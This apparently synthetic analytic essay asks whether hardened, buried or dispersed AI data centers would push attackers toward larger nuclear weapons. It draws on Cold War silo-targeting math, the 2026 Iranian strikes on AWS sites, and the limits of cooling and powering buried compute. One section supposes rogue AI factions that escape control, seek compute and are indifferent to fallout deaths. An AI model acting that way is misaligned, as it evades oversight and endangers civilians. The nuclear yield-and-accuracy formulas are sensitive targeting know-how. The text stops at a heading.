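# Hardened and buried data centers and the pressure toward larger nuclear weapons

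## What the question is and the terms it needs

AI systems run on specialized chips, which their owners keep by the thousand in data centers. These large buildings can draw as much electricity as a town and turn nearly all of it into heat. The chips and data centers together are called compute. Most data centers stand in the open behind ordinary walls. That mattered little when nobody wanted to bomb them, but strikes hit data centers in 2026, so owners now have a reason to consider protecting them.

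During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union put their land-based missiles in silos, concrete shafts with heavy lids, and dug command bunkers deep into rock. Each side then looked for weapons that could destroy what the other had protected. At various times they favored larger nuclear explosions, explosions at ground level and more warheads, any of which can kill people far from the target.

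The question is whether protected data centers would set off the same search, and whether it would go further if some of the attackers were AI systems with no particular concern for human life. Hardly anyone has made the whole argument in print. Nuclear analysts have written about silos and bunkers, and AI researchers have written about rogue systems and the incentive to acquire resources, but the connection between the two is an inference.

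### The chain

Laid out step by step, the claim has five links:

1. Compute becomes worth attacking.
2. Its owner hardens it, buries it or disperses it.
3. The weapons that the attacker already has no longer suffice.
4. The attacker turns to higher yields, lower bursts or more warheads.
5. People far from the target die of fallout.

If the attacker is an AI faction, a sixth link might be that it is indifferent to those deaths, so they do not limit its choice of weapons.

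Some strategists already take the value of compute as a target for granted. Under the proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. But the claim needs all five links, and doubts about them compound. Someone who thought each link 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, would have to put the whole chain at about one in three. (The 80 percent is purely for illustration.)

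### Hardening, burial and dispersal

Hardening means building a structure to withstand blast and shock, with thick reinforced concrete, heavy doors and equipment on shock mounts. A hardened building can sit on the surface at a known location. Its owner relies on the attacker being unable to produce enough blast pressure to destroy it.

An attack on a buried facility has to reach it through soil or rock. The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), a study that the US Congress ordered, counts a target as deeply buried if it lies below the crater of the largest nuclear weapon that an attacker might use on it. The threshold therefore depends on the attacker's arsenal, and a bunker could stop being deeply buried if the attacker built a big enough bomb. Some of the facilities that concerned the council lie more than 300 meters down in rock.

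Hardening and burial overlap. A missile silo is underground, but its lid is at the surface, and whether the missile survives usually depends on the pressure at the lid. Analysts therefore treat silos as hardened targets and reserve the term "deeply buried" for bunkers and tunnels.

Dispersal protects an asset by spreading it over many sites so that no single strike destroys most of it. Each site may stay as fragile as before. An owner with ten equal data centers loses a tenth of the total to one successful warhead, however small. So dispersal mainly raises the number of weapons an attacker needs, while hardening and burial make each site harder for a weapon to destroy.

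### Yield, overpressure, accuracy and height of burst

The yield of a nuclear weapon is the energy of its explosion, stated as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton (kt) is 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton (Mt) is a million tons. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) equates 20 kt with the Hiroshima bomb and gives 1 Mt, fifty times as much, as typical of Soviet weapons.

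Destruction does not grow in step with yield. To compare arsenals, the budget office used a measure called equivalent megatons, which stands for the urban area that a set of weapons can destroy:

EMT = N × Y^(2/3)

Here N is the number of weapons and Y is the yield of each in megatons. One 1 Mt weapon scores 1, while fifty 20 kt weapons, with the same total energy, score about 3.7. Many small weapons are therefore more effective than one large one at flattening ordinary buildings over a wide area, and an attacker who wants a very large yield usually has another kind of target in mind.

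Overpressure is the air pressure above normal in a blast wave, measured in pounds per square inch (psi). It falls off quickly with distance from the explosion. A car tire holds roughly 32 psi above the air outside it. The budget office assumed that the silos of the Minuteman, the main US land-based missile, would survive 2,000 psi, about sixty times as much. Only a small zone around an explosion reaches pressures that high, and the silo has to be inside it for the attack to succeed. An attacker can make that more likely with a larger yield, which widens the zone, or with a more accurate missile, which lands closer to the silo.

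Analysts express accuracy as circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads land. Some of the rest land well outside it.

The last choice is the height of the burst. In an air burst, the weapon explodes high enough that the fireball does not touch the ground. In a surface burst, it explodes at or very near the ground and draws soil into the fireball, and much of that soil falls back as radioactive debris. The glossary of *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, defines the optimum height as the one at which a weapon produces a desired effect over the largest area. That height is high in the air for wrecking houses but low or on the ground for cracking a very hard target, because the highest pressures occur only near the explosion.

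The same glossary defines local fallout as the particles that reach the ground within 24 hours, and describes this cutoff as somewhat arbitrary. Finer particles rise higher, travel around the world and come down over months or years. Local fallout matters most for the chain because it can settle in dangerous amounts on people who were not near the blast.

### Precedents among states

Parts of the chain have happened before, with missiles and bunkers instead of compute. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Threats Go Deep* recounts one case that Major General Gary Curtin, then director of the Pentagon's Defense Special Weapons Agency, described to reporters in July 1997. Some states had sheltered important facilities in "cut-and-cover" bunkers, made by digging a pit, putting up the structure and covering it over. US forces destroyed many of these in the 1991 Gulf War. Curtin said that owners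 elsewhere took note and began building into mountains. By 2005 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had counted about 10,000 known or suspected hard and deeply buried targets worldwide. The National Research Council said they were meant to conceal and protect leaders, military and industrial personnel, weapons and equipment.

*United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985) directly addresses whether protection defeats existing weapons. Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Leitenberg writes that a missile of moderate accuracy and yield may have a substantial counterforce capability against a silo built to withstand 300 psi, but that the same missile's capability "probably disappears" if the silo is hardened to 2,000 psi.

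In June 2025 the United States dropped conventional bombs on Iran's nuclear facilities, including the buried site at Fordo, which two officers at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency had studied for more than 15 years. Military.com's *Pentagon Office That Designed Bombs for Iran Strikes Can't Say If They Reached the Needed Depth* (2025) reports that more than two weeks after the strikes, senior officials at that agency could not say whether the bombs had reached the bunkers. The bombs may have worked, but the case suggests that burial can leave an attacker unsure of the result even after long preparation, and that the attacker may therefore want more margin next time.

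The United States once relied on high-yield bombs to threaten deeply buried targets. The National Research Council reports that the weapon for the deepest known targets was the B53, the largest-yield bomb in the US inventory, which did not penetrate the ground. The United States later retired the B53 and modified a smaller bomb to penetrate a short distance before exploding. Interest in using nuclear weapons against buried targets continued after the Cold War. Congress asked the Defense and Energy departments to study the problem. Bleek's *Report Says U.S. Studying New Nuclear Capabilities* reports that the resulting study showed both departments actively studying new or modified nuclear weapons, though it did not call for any.

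*The Effects of Nuclear War* estimates that a US attack on Soviet missile silos alone would kill from under 1 percent to 4 percent of the Soviet population. The low figures assume smaller weapons in air bursts, and the high ones assume larger weapons in ground bursts. The Soviet Union had some 260 million people at the time, so 4 percent is about ten million. Because yield and burst height change together across this range, it cannot show which of them causes more of the deaths. But an attack on many more targets, with small air bursts, favorable winds and some warning, would kill far fewer people than a silo-only attack with large ground bursts.

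### What an AI faction is

An AI faction is an AI system, or a group of them, that pursues its own aims in conflict with other such groups, with or without human allies. No AI faction has yet fought another over data centers. The idea comes from work on how AI systems might escape human control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes several routes to that loss of control. A system might pursue a flawed objective to an extreme, its goals might drift as its surroundings change, or, in some cases, it might seek power as a rational means to its other goals.

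Compute comes in through power-seeking. Many writers have argued, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes, that more power, more resources and a better ability to survive would help an AI system reach almost any goal. Compute bears on all of these. A system that loses the chips it runs on stops running, and one that gains chips can run more copies of itself or train a successor. It would have strong reasons to guard its own compute and to worry about a rival's. (It might also prefer to capture the rival's chips, in which case a nuclear weapon is a poor choice of tool.)

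It is much less clear whether rival AI systems would fight. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "conflict" for any outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that some party could have done better without another doing worse. This includes wasteful bargains as well as wars, so predictions of conflict in this sense are weak evidence for predictions of bombing. According to the paper, AI systems could help settle disputes by searching for compromises, monitoring agreements or mediating, but delegating decisions to them could also make conflict faster and larger.

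The sixth link would be indifference, and the support for it so far is mostly analogy. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares a misaligned superintelligence to the European states that divided Africa among themselves in the late nineteenth century, drawing borders with little regard for the people who lived there. The comparison fits the indifference well enough but fits the fighting less well, since the essay describes the powers dividing the territory by negotiation.

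This scenario is hypothetical, and the historical record applies to it only partly. The physics is the same for every attacker, since a structure hardened to 2,000 psi withstands the same blast pressure whoever attacks it. But the Cold War record also reflects the choices of human states, whose leaders had populations to lose, feared retaliation and took years to design and build a weapon. An AI faction might choose differently, favoring either larger or smaller weapons than those states did.

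### Where the chain could break

Two possibilities do most to put the chain in doubt, and neither depends on what AI systems turn out to want.

One is that a better weapon need not be a bigger one. The Congressional Budget Office worked through the case of a reliable missile fired at a 2,000 psi silo:

| Yield | CEP | Chance of destroying the silo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mt | 1,200 feet | under 50 percent |
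| 1 Mt | 600 feet | almost 90 percent |
| 20 kt | 600 feet | under 20 percent |

Halving the CEP turned a poor weapon into a very good one with no increase in yield. Yield still mattered, as the 20 kt case shows, at least at the accuracies of the 1970s. The comparable improvement against bunkers is the earth penetrator, which enters the ground before exploding so that more of its energy becomes ground shock. It needs much less yield than a surface burst to destroy the same bunker. But according to *Many Deaths Still Expected With Earth-Penetrating Nuclear Weapons* (2005), a National Academies announcement, it cannot go deep enough to avoid massive casualties at ground level, and it could kill a million people or more in a heavily populated area. A smaller yield reduces casualties less than one might hope if the weapon explodes near the surface and the target is near a city.

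An attacker could also stop a protected site from working by cutting off what it depends on while leaving its protected core intact, which military writers call functional defeat. According to the National Research Council, US plans for buried targets in 2005 already included special forces, information operations and conventional weapons alongside nuclear ones, though some of the weapons were still in development, including a conventional bomb meant to put tunnels out of action. A bunker full of stored weapons can still serve its purpose after months sealed and without power, but a data center has to keep running, which takes electricity, cooling and a connection to the outside. How far its owner can protect those along with the chips is an engineering question.

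## Protecting data centers: what can be buried and what cannot

### The Gulf strikes of 2026

In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. A nearby strike the same morning damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, written by Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia for the London defense think tank RUSI, calls the strikes the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

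Jarnecki and Sylvia consider it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the buildings in the UAE, but they doubt that Iran knew whether US or Israeli forces were using them. They suggest that Iran's motives were largely economic and psychological: to scare off investors, hurt American companies, and disrupt banking and payments. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, adds an Iranian news agency's claim that Iran struck the Bahrain site to learn how such centers support enemy military and intelligence work. The strikes therefore only partly support the first link of the chain. Iran did attack data centers, but neither account suggests that it was trying to stop anyone from training an AI system.

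The drones' conventional explosives were enough to damage the data centers. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) relays AWS's account of structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from fighting the fires. Centrum.cz's Czech article *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* describes an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider. According to that document, 14 racks (cabinets of servers) had stopped working in the building that took the direct hit, and another five were affected. Water had also come in, and the cooling had failed. If that count is complete, the drone itself disabled few servers, and much of the disruption came from failures in the systems around them.

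Recovery has been slow. AWS expected to need several months to restore its UAE service, according to a statement in Mobile Europe's *Amazon says UAE, Bahrain data centres will take months to repair*. In September it told customers that it could not restore data held only in one of its UAE zones or only in Bahrain, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). An AWS zone is one or more data centers kept physically apart from the others in the region so that a fire or power failure cannot disable all of them. In Bahrain the damage spread across several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed the system to survive.

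The attacks continued in April, when a second AWS site in Bahrain was damaged, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). On March 31 Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps had named 18 technology companies as targets, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Intel and Oracle, as bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) reported. Days later the Guards claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. Dubai's government denied it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*. The Jerusalem Post then reported that, according to the authorities, debris had fallen on the facade of an Oracle building and injured nobody. The official account mentions only a building, though some later writers describe this as damage to an Oracle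 data center.

### The redesign in the Emirates

Besides the three cloud sites, the UAE had at stake a campus near Abu Dhabi that it is building with American partners and that could eventually draw 5 gigawatts (GW), or 5,000 megawatts (MW), of electricity. The first phase, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, is priced at $30 billion. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), an opinion article, calculates that at full load this phase alone would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centers combined use now.

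On September 11, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported that the government was rethinking the design. Reuters spoke to six unnamed people, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four said the single campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country, and that officials were considering air defenses and putting some facilities underground. Two said facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. Other measures under discussion were blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. The first phase would go ahead at its current site, with some protection against air attack.

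G42, the Emirati company leading the project, neither confirmed nor denied the redesign to Reuters, saying that work was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. In late October, EnterpriseAM still described the redesign as not final, and The National noted that everything beyond the first phase existed only as plans. An executive at a state-owned AI company says in El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* that work at the site never stopped. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that parts of Dubai's new airport may also go underground.

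The second link looks fairly strong on this evidence. Within about six months of the first strikes, an owner was reportedly considering hardening, burial and dispersal together. But the owner was responding to drones and missiles with conventional warheads, and a roof that stops a drone may do very little against a nuclear weapon. Nothing in the Reuters account suggests that anyone in the UAE is designing for a nuclear attack. An attacker who already had nuclear weapons would not need larger ones to defeat most of the measures on the list. The mountain sites might be an exception, depending on their depth, though the sources describe them as places to keep sensitive data rather than most of the chips.

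### Data centers already underground

Operators in the United States, China and Europe have put data centers in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. Iron Mountain, a company that began storing bank records underground in the 1950s, has one of the larger ones. It rents out 330,000 square feet of data center space in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania, Semafor reported before the Gulf strikes. Floor area is a poor measure of how much computing happens there, because a room full of AI chips can draw ten or more times as much power as a room of the same size full of backup drives.

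Power figures are available for newer proposals. Traysar, a company that develops underground construction technology for the US military, has a truck-mounted drilling platform called Terminus. It plans to work with Armada, which makes data centers in transportable modules, to put AI computing underground and network the sites so that critical work never depends on a single one. ServerNews, a Russian trade outlet, puts Armada's largest module at 10 MW and the next largest at 1.77 MW. A buried 10 MW module makes sense for keeping a military command system running, but it is too small for training the largest models. Matching the power of the 1 GW Stargate UAE would take 100 of these modules, and matching the full 5 GW campus would take 500.

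Most of the public prices for burying data centers come from Larry Hall, who owns Survival Condo, a Kansas firm that builds and converts bunkers. He told Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, that a new underground, nuclear-hardened data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice as much as building above ground. An underground shelter the size of an average data center might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. He expected construction to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. These figures are closer to a seller's quote than an engineering estimate, because Hall has an interest in making bunkers sound affordable and the builders who spoke to Semafor before the war could not point to a completed project.

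Even so, neither floor space nor concrete appears to be the main obstacle. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, say an AI rack draws over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for an ordinary one. At 100 kilowatts each, 10,000 racks would use a gigawatt. At three square meters per rack, including its share of the aisle, they would cover 30,000 square meters, or about 320,000 square feet, slightly less than Iron Mountain already rents out in its mine. At Hall's price, the space would cost roughly $650 million, or about 2 percent of Stargate UAE's cost. The true figure could be several times higher and still be small compared with the cost of the chips.

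For an owner who believes it is in a race, another year or two of construction could matter more than the added cost. In *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets* (Kitson, 2026), Mehdi Paryavi, who founded a data center think tank and advises the United Nations, concedes that underground construction and similar protection may slow the expansion of AI. A quote for a bunker also leaves out most of what a data center needs to operate.

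### What a site needs from outside

Kahn describes data centers as sprawling complexes that depend on exposed cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines. He cites Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who points out that losing some of the chillers can take a whole site offline. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said in November that protection has to extend past the data hall to substations, cable routes and undersea links (Khaleej Times, *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach*, 2026).

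Of the things a data center needs from outside, electricity is the one owners can come closest to supplying from inside. Cables are easy to bury, but most of the power stations and substations they connect to are above ground. Batteries can also be buried, but they cannot power a large data center for long. One project in the UAE combines 5.2 GW of solar panels, which have to stay on the surface, with 19 GWh of batteries to deliver a steady 1 GW. Without solar power, those batteries would run a 1 GW data center for 19 hours.

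Diesel stores more energy in less space. A good generator gets about 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity from a liter, so a 100 MW site would burn about 600,000 liters a day and a 1 GW site about 6 million. A month's supply for the larger site would fill a large oil tanker. The engines also need air and produce exhaust, so a site that runs on diesel cannot be sealed completely. A buried nuclear reactor would solve the fuel problem for years, but it would add a lot of heat, since a typical reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity.

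Fiber links are easier to bury than any of this, and much of the world's fiber already is. The weak points tend to be further from the site. According to Kahn, 17 undersea cables pass through the Red Sea, carrying most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. A data center that lost its links could no longer answer users' questions, but it could keep training a model on data it already holds until the model was needed elsewhere.

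Shortages of spare parts or staff would take longer to shut down a buried data center. An owner can stock chips, pumps and circuit breakers underground, and staff can live there. One bunker that Hall priced had 11 floors of living quarters and four floors for the data center. Large transformers and chillers are harder to stockpile. Centrum.cz reports that after the Gulf strikes, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made it slower and more expensive to move heavy electrical and cooling equipment, and further attacks interrupted the repairs.

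### The heat problem

Burial makes a data center harder to cool. A data center gives off heat almost as fast as it draws power, for as long as the chips run. On the surface, fans and cooling towers release that heat into the air. If the data center is buried, the owner must move the heat to the surface or store it underground.

Storing it takes a very large amount of water. A 100 MW site running for one day (86,400 seconds) produces

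100,000,000 W × 86,400 s = 8.64 × 10^12 joules.

Warming a cubic meter of water by 1 degree C takes about 4.19 million joules, so warming it by 30 degrees takes about 126 million. Absorbing the day's heat would therefore take about 69,000 cubic meters of water, enough to fill 27 Olympic swimming pools. A 1 GW site would need ten times as much, about 690,000 cubic meters, each day.

Evaporating the water removes nearly 20 times as much heat per cubic meter, which is why many data centers do it. But the vapor has to escape, so the site needs an opening to the air. The Modern War Institute says some larger data centers use up to 5 million gallons (19,000 cubic meters) of water a day. Evaporating that much would remove heat at a rate of roughly half a gigawatt, so the published figure is reasonably consistent with the physics.

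| Needed for one day | 100 MW site | 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|
| Water, if the site stores the heat by warming it 30 degrees C | 69,000 cubic meters | 690,000 cubic meters |
| Water, if the site evaporates it and vents the vapor | 3,600 cubic meters | 36,000 cubic meters |
| Diesel, if the site makes its own power | 600 cubic meters | 6,000 cubic meters |

The surrounding rock is a poor substitute for cooling equipment because it conducts heat slowly. It is cool underground, as sellers of bunkers point out, and that does save on air conditioning for a small server room, but a large data center produces too much heat. In a day, heat travels only about 30 centimeters into a granite wall. If the wall were 30 degrees hotter than the rock behind it, absorbing one day's heat from a 100 MW site would take more than a third of a square kilometer of bare wall, about 12 times the floor area that Iron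 Mountain rents out. The wall would absorb less heat the next day because the rock nearest it would already be warm.

### How long a sealed site could run

Hall told Semafor that a bunker data center could keep running for at least a few years after a disaster, using diesel tanks, wind turbines, batteries and nuclear reactors. No independent figure supports this, and the wind turbines would have to stand above ground. The heat calculation allows a rough check of the claim because it shows how the running time depends on size.

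A reservoir of a million cubic meters, a cube 100 meters on each side, could cool a 100 MW site for about two weeks or a 1 GW site for about a day and a half while warming by 30 degrees. This assumes that power still arrives by cable and that the site has no other way to shed heat. If a buried reactor supplied the power, the reservoir would also have to absorb the reactor's waste heat, and those times would fall to about five days and 12 hours. At 2 MW, with outside power, the same reservoir would last two years. Hall's "few years" may therefore be plausible for a site about the size of Armada's 1.77 MW module, but it is several hundred times too long for a gigawatt of AI chips.

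An owner could protect the cooling system without sealing the site completely by spreading cooling units over a wide area, building more than it needs, and keeping spares in the tunnel. It could also release heat into the sea or a river through pipes with several outlets. The reported UAE plan takes a similar approach, with redundant power and cooling. These measures make the site harder to shut down, but they leave equipment on the surface that an attacker can reach with conventional weapons, which makes functional defeat possible.

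The owner could also switch off most of the chips. A site at 2 percent of its normal load produces 2 percent of the heat, and one that shuts down produces almost none. The hardware would survive, and the owner could restart it once the cooling was restored. Burial can therefore protect the chips but not a training run, which an attacker can interrupt by destroying the cooling units. Their depth pushes the attacker toward a heavier weapon only if the aim is to make sure the chips never run again.

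Data is far easier to protect than compute. A paper from the fiber maker Corning, *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), puts current large language models at around a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up two terabytes, and a server the size of two pizza boxes can hold dozens of terabytes. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions. An owner could hide a finished model in a hundred places for very little money, and no bomb of any size could reliably destroy every copy. Hiding the machines needed to run the model at scale or train the next one would cost more.

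### What dispersal costs

The remaining option is to spread the chips across more sites. Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, urge governments to prioritize geographic dispersion. Paryavi, in Kitson, would instead concentrate data centers in a few heavily guarded zones, partly because labor and energy are scarce. His point about scarcity has some merit, since every extra site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling. The Gulf strikes also showed that modest dispersal offers limited protection. AWS's zones are typically within about 100 kilometers of one another, and that separation guards against a local fire but not against an attack by a country with many drones.

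Dispersal doesn't slow everyday use of AI much, because each site can hold its own copy of a model and answer its own share of questions. Training is harder to split because the chips have to keep exchanging results. In data parallelism, the most common way of dividing the work, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes a different batch of text and calculates how its copy should change. The groups average these proposed changes, called gradients, then update every copy in the same way and start the next step.

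*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that each training step for one of Meta's Llama models takes 6.2 seconds. The chips have to combine their gradients at every step, and the paper's figures imply that this moves about 800 gigabytes each time, or more than a terabit per second in each direction. If the exchange takes longer than the computing, the chips sit idle.

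Distance adds a delay that no amount of money removes. According to *Agora* (2026), which proposes a way to train models over the internet, conventional training assumes that a message passes between chips in less than ten microseconds. Light takes about five microseconds to cover one kilometer of ordinary fiber. Between two sites 300 kilometers apart, a one-way trip therefore takes 1.5 milliseconds, at least 150 times longer. That is still tiny next to a six-second step. It becomes expensive when chips have to exchange many small messages within the step, each waiting for the one before. The Corning team simulated training across two sites between 0.3 and 1,000 kilometers apart, with up to 8,192 chips, and describes the loss of chip use at tens to hundreds of kilometers as potentially significant. (Corning makes fiber, and the study compares ordinary fiber with a faster hollow-core kind.)

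Limited bandwidth may be the more common problem. *GeoPipe* (2025) notes that sites usually share their connections with other traffic, and that slow links can badly degrade training. In a small test with four machines, *Taming Latency and Bandwidth* (2025) found that throughput fell to half its maximum once the links dropped below 2 gigabits per second and the delay passed 200 milliseconds. Those are the conditions of a poor connection between continents, and a government that spread a project over one small country could do much better by laying its own fiber.

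Engineers have two main ways to reduce the penalty. One is to keep chips computing while data is in transit. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds some of the model's layers and passes its output to the next site, so a slow link leaves chips waiting. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) identifies these gaps as a reason that training across regions takes longer. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) used better scheduling to cut training time by up to 33.6 percent compared with older schedules under the same memory limits. That figure does not measure how much slower two sites are than one. With more memory, the method came close to the efficiency of an ideal schedule with no delays.

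The other way is to communicate less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a case in which sites exchange a hundredth as much data each time, and do so a hundredth as often. They would then need about 13 megabytes per second, which a good home internet connection can provide. The paper calls this adjustment rough and a large source of error, and it affects estimates of how little communication a hidden training run might need. Copies of the model that synchronize so rarely can diverge, and the finished model may be somewhat worse for the same amount of computing.

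No published test establishes the penalty for the largest models. GeoPipe's testbed had 64 chips in three data centers and the Corning study was a simulation, while Modern War Institute reports training clusters of more than 100,000 chips. But companies are learning to train across sites for reasons unrelated to bombs. Chen and colleagues say that training large models already takes more than a single data center can supply, and *GeoPipe* cites access to more energy sources as one reason to spread the work.

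An owner with gigawatts of computing to protect would probably spend less by spreading it across many moderately hardened sites with duplicate power and cooling, and burying deeply only copies of models and perhaps a few tens of megawatts of essential computing. An attacker would then mostly need more weapons, and would need more powerful ones only for the small part that was deeply buried.

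## Hard silos: how yield and accuracy trade off

A data center that is hardened but not deeply buried presents an attacker with much the same problem as a missile silo. It survives near misses that would destroy an ordinary building, so a warhead has to land closer or have a higher yield.

### The cube-root rule

How much bigger depends on how quickly blast weakens with distance. Hafemeister, in *Science and society test VIII*, derives the relationship from the gas law. The pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume is proportional to the heat in it. Here the heat comes from the bomb, and the volume is a sphere that grows as the cube of its radius. Close to the explosion, therefore,

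P ∝ Y / r³

where P is the overpressure, Y the yield and r the distance. It follows that the distance at which the blast reaches a given overpressure grows as the cube root of the yield, Y^(1/3). To double that distance, an attacker needs eight times the yield. To make it ten times as long, the attacker needs a thousand times the yield.

For a 0.75 Mt explosion at ground level, Hafemeister calculates that the pressure reaches 600 psi out to 510 meters, 2,000 psi out to 335 meters and 5,000 psi out to 245 meters. The distance shrinks only with roughly the cube root of the silo's hardness, so making a 2,000 psi silo two and a half times as strong only forces the warhead to land 90 meters closer. Hardening also has a limit, because no silo survives inside the crater. Hafemeister puts the crater's radius at about 140 meters in rock for this yield, though he mentions evidence that such estimates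 were too large by about a factor of two.

### Half the CEP or eight times the yield

An attacker can't choose exactly where a warhead lands, so what matters is how far from the silo it can explode and still destroy it, compared with how widely warheads scatter. The standard measure is the lethality, K:

K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

The numerator of K is proportional to the area in which the warhead would destroy a hard target, and the denominator to the area over which warheads scatter. Yield is in megatons and CEP in nautical miles (1,852 meters each). Witnesses used K to compare American and Soviet missiles when the US Senate considered SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty.

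A 1 Mt warhead with a CEP of 0.2 nautical miles (370 meters) has a lethality of 1/0.04 = 25. Halving the CEP raises the lethality to 1/0.01 = 100. An attacker who can't improve the guidance has to raise the yield to 8 Mt to get the same result, since 8^(2/3) = 4 and 4/0.04 = 100.

K describes only the weapon. To bring in the silo, Hafemeister uses a formula for the chance that one reliable warhead destroys a silo of hardness H, in psi:

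Chance = 1 − e^(−K / (0.22 × H^(2/3)))

Yield and hardness enter this formula only as a ratio. If a silo is made seven times as hard, the attacker can cancel the improvement by using seven times the yield or by cutting the CEP roughly in half. The table applies the formula to a silo rebuilt from 300 to 2,000 psi, the case Leitenberg used to show how hardening defeats a moderate weapon.

| Silo | Yield | CEP | Chance of destroying it |
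|---|---|---|---|
| 300 psi | 1 Mt | 370 m | 92 percent |
| 2,000 psi | 1 Mt | 370 m | 51 percent |
| 2,000 psi | 6.7 Mt | 370 m | 92 percent |
| 2,000 psi | 1 Mt | 197 m | 92 percent |

The third row shows the simplest form of the claim that protection leads to larger weapons, and the fourth row shows how to avoid that result. Small improvements in accuracy also help more than small increases in yield. Hafemeister calculates that for a Soviet warhead aimed at a Minuteman silo, 10 percent more yield improves the odds of destroying the silo by 3.8 percent, while a 10 percent smaller CEP improves them by 11.3 percent.

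### Soft missiles, hard silos and very large warheads

The earliest long-range missiles had little protection. According to *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983), even in the early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union stopped atmospheric nuclear testing, the hardest targets that interested planners were roughly a tenth as hard as the 2,000 psi silos of two decades later. That would put them at around 200 psi.

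Many Soviet silos were softer still. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on defense industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, to show that the silos of the SS-11 and SS-9, the core of the Soviet missile force in the late 1960s, could withstand no more than 30 psi. By 1979 the Soviet Union had rebuilt more than 800 of its 1,400 silos. The best of them, about a quarter of the total, could withstand 1,500 psi, but 41 percent were still at 150 psi or less.

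American intelligence estimated the hardness of Soviet silos at 5,000 psi, and in some cases at 15,000 to 25,000. At a fixed accuracy, the required yield is proportional to the hardness, so a planner who believed 15,000 psi when the true figure was 1,500 would have asked for ten times the yield needed. The pressure toward larger weapons depends on how much protection an attacker thinks it faces, and an owner who keeps a bunker's strength secret may add to that pressure.

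Warheads in the 1960s had much higher yields than later ones. The American Titan II carried a single 9 Mt warhead, and most SS-9s carried a single 20 Mt warhead, with a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The SS-18, which replaced the SS-9 from 1974, also had a 20 Mt version, but the Soviet Union deployed only about 30 of them. The rest carried eight or ten smaller warheads each. The next table applies Hafemeister's formula to a 2,000 psi silo, using yields and accuracies from Podvig and assuming that the missile works.

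| SS-18 version | Yield of each warhead | CEP | Chance of destroying the silo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation (1974), single warhead | 20 Mt | 700 m | 77 percent |
| First generation, ten warheads | 0.4 Mt | 700 m | 10 percent |
| Second generation (1979), ten warheads | 0.5 Mt | 370 m | 36 percent |
| Third generation (1988), ten warheads | 0.8 Mt | 220 m | 83 percent |

With 1974 guidance, a 20 Mt warhead had a good chance of destroying an American silo, while a 0.4 Mt warhead had almost none. By 1988, a warhead with one twenty-fifth the yield of the 20 Mt one had a slightly better chance than the larger warhead had in 1974.

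Average yields fell accordingly. Podvig's deployment figures imply that the warheads on Soviet heavy missiles (the SS-9 and SS-18) averaged about 16 Mt in 1970 and less than 0.8 Mt in 1990, even with the 30 largest warheads still in service. The number of warheads on those missiles rose from about 230 to about 2,800 over the same period. For American missiles, Hafemeister compares the Titan's 9 Mt with 170 to 335 kt for Minuteman warheads and 50 to 100 kt for submarine warheads.

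### The burst-height fuze

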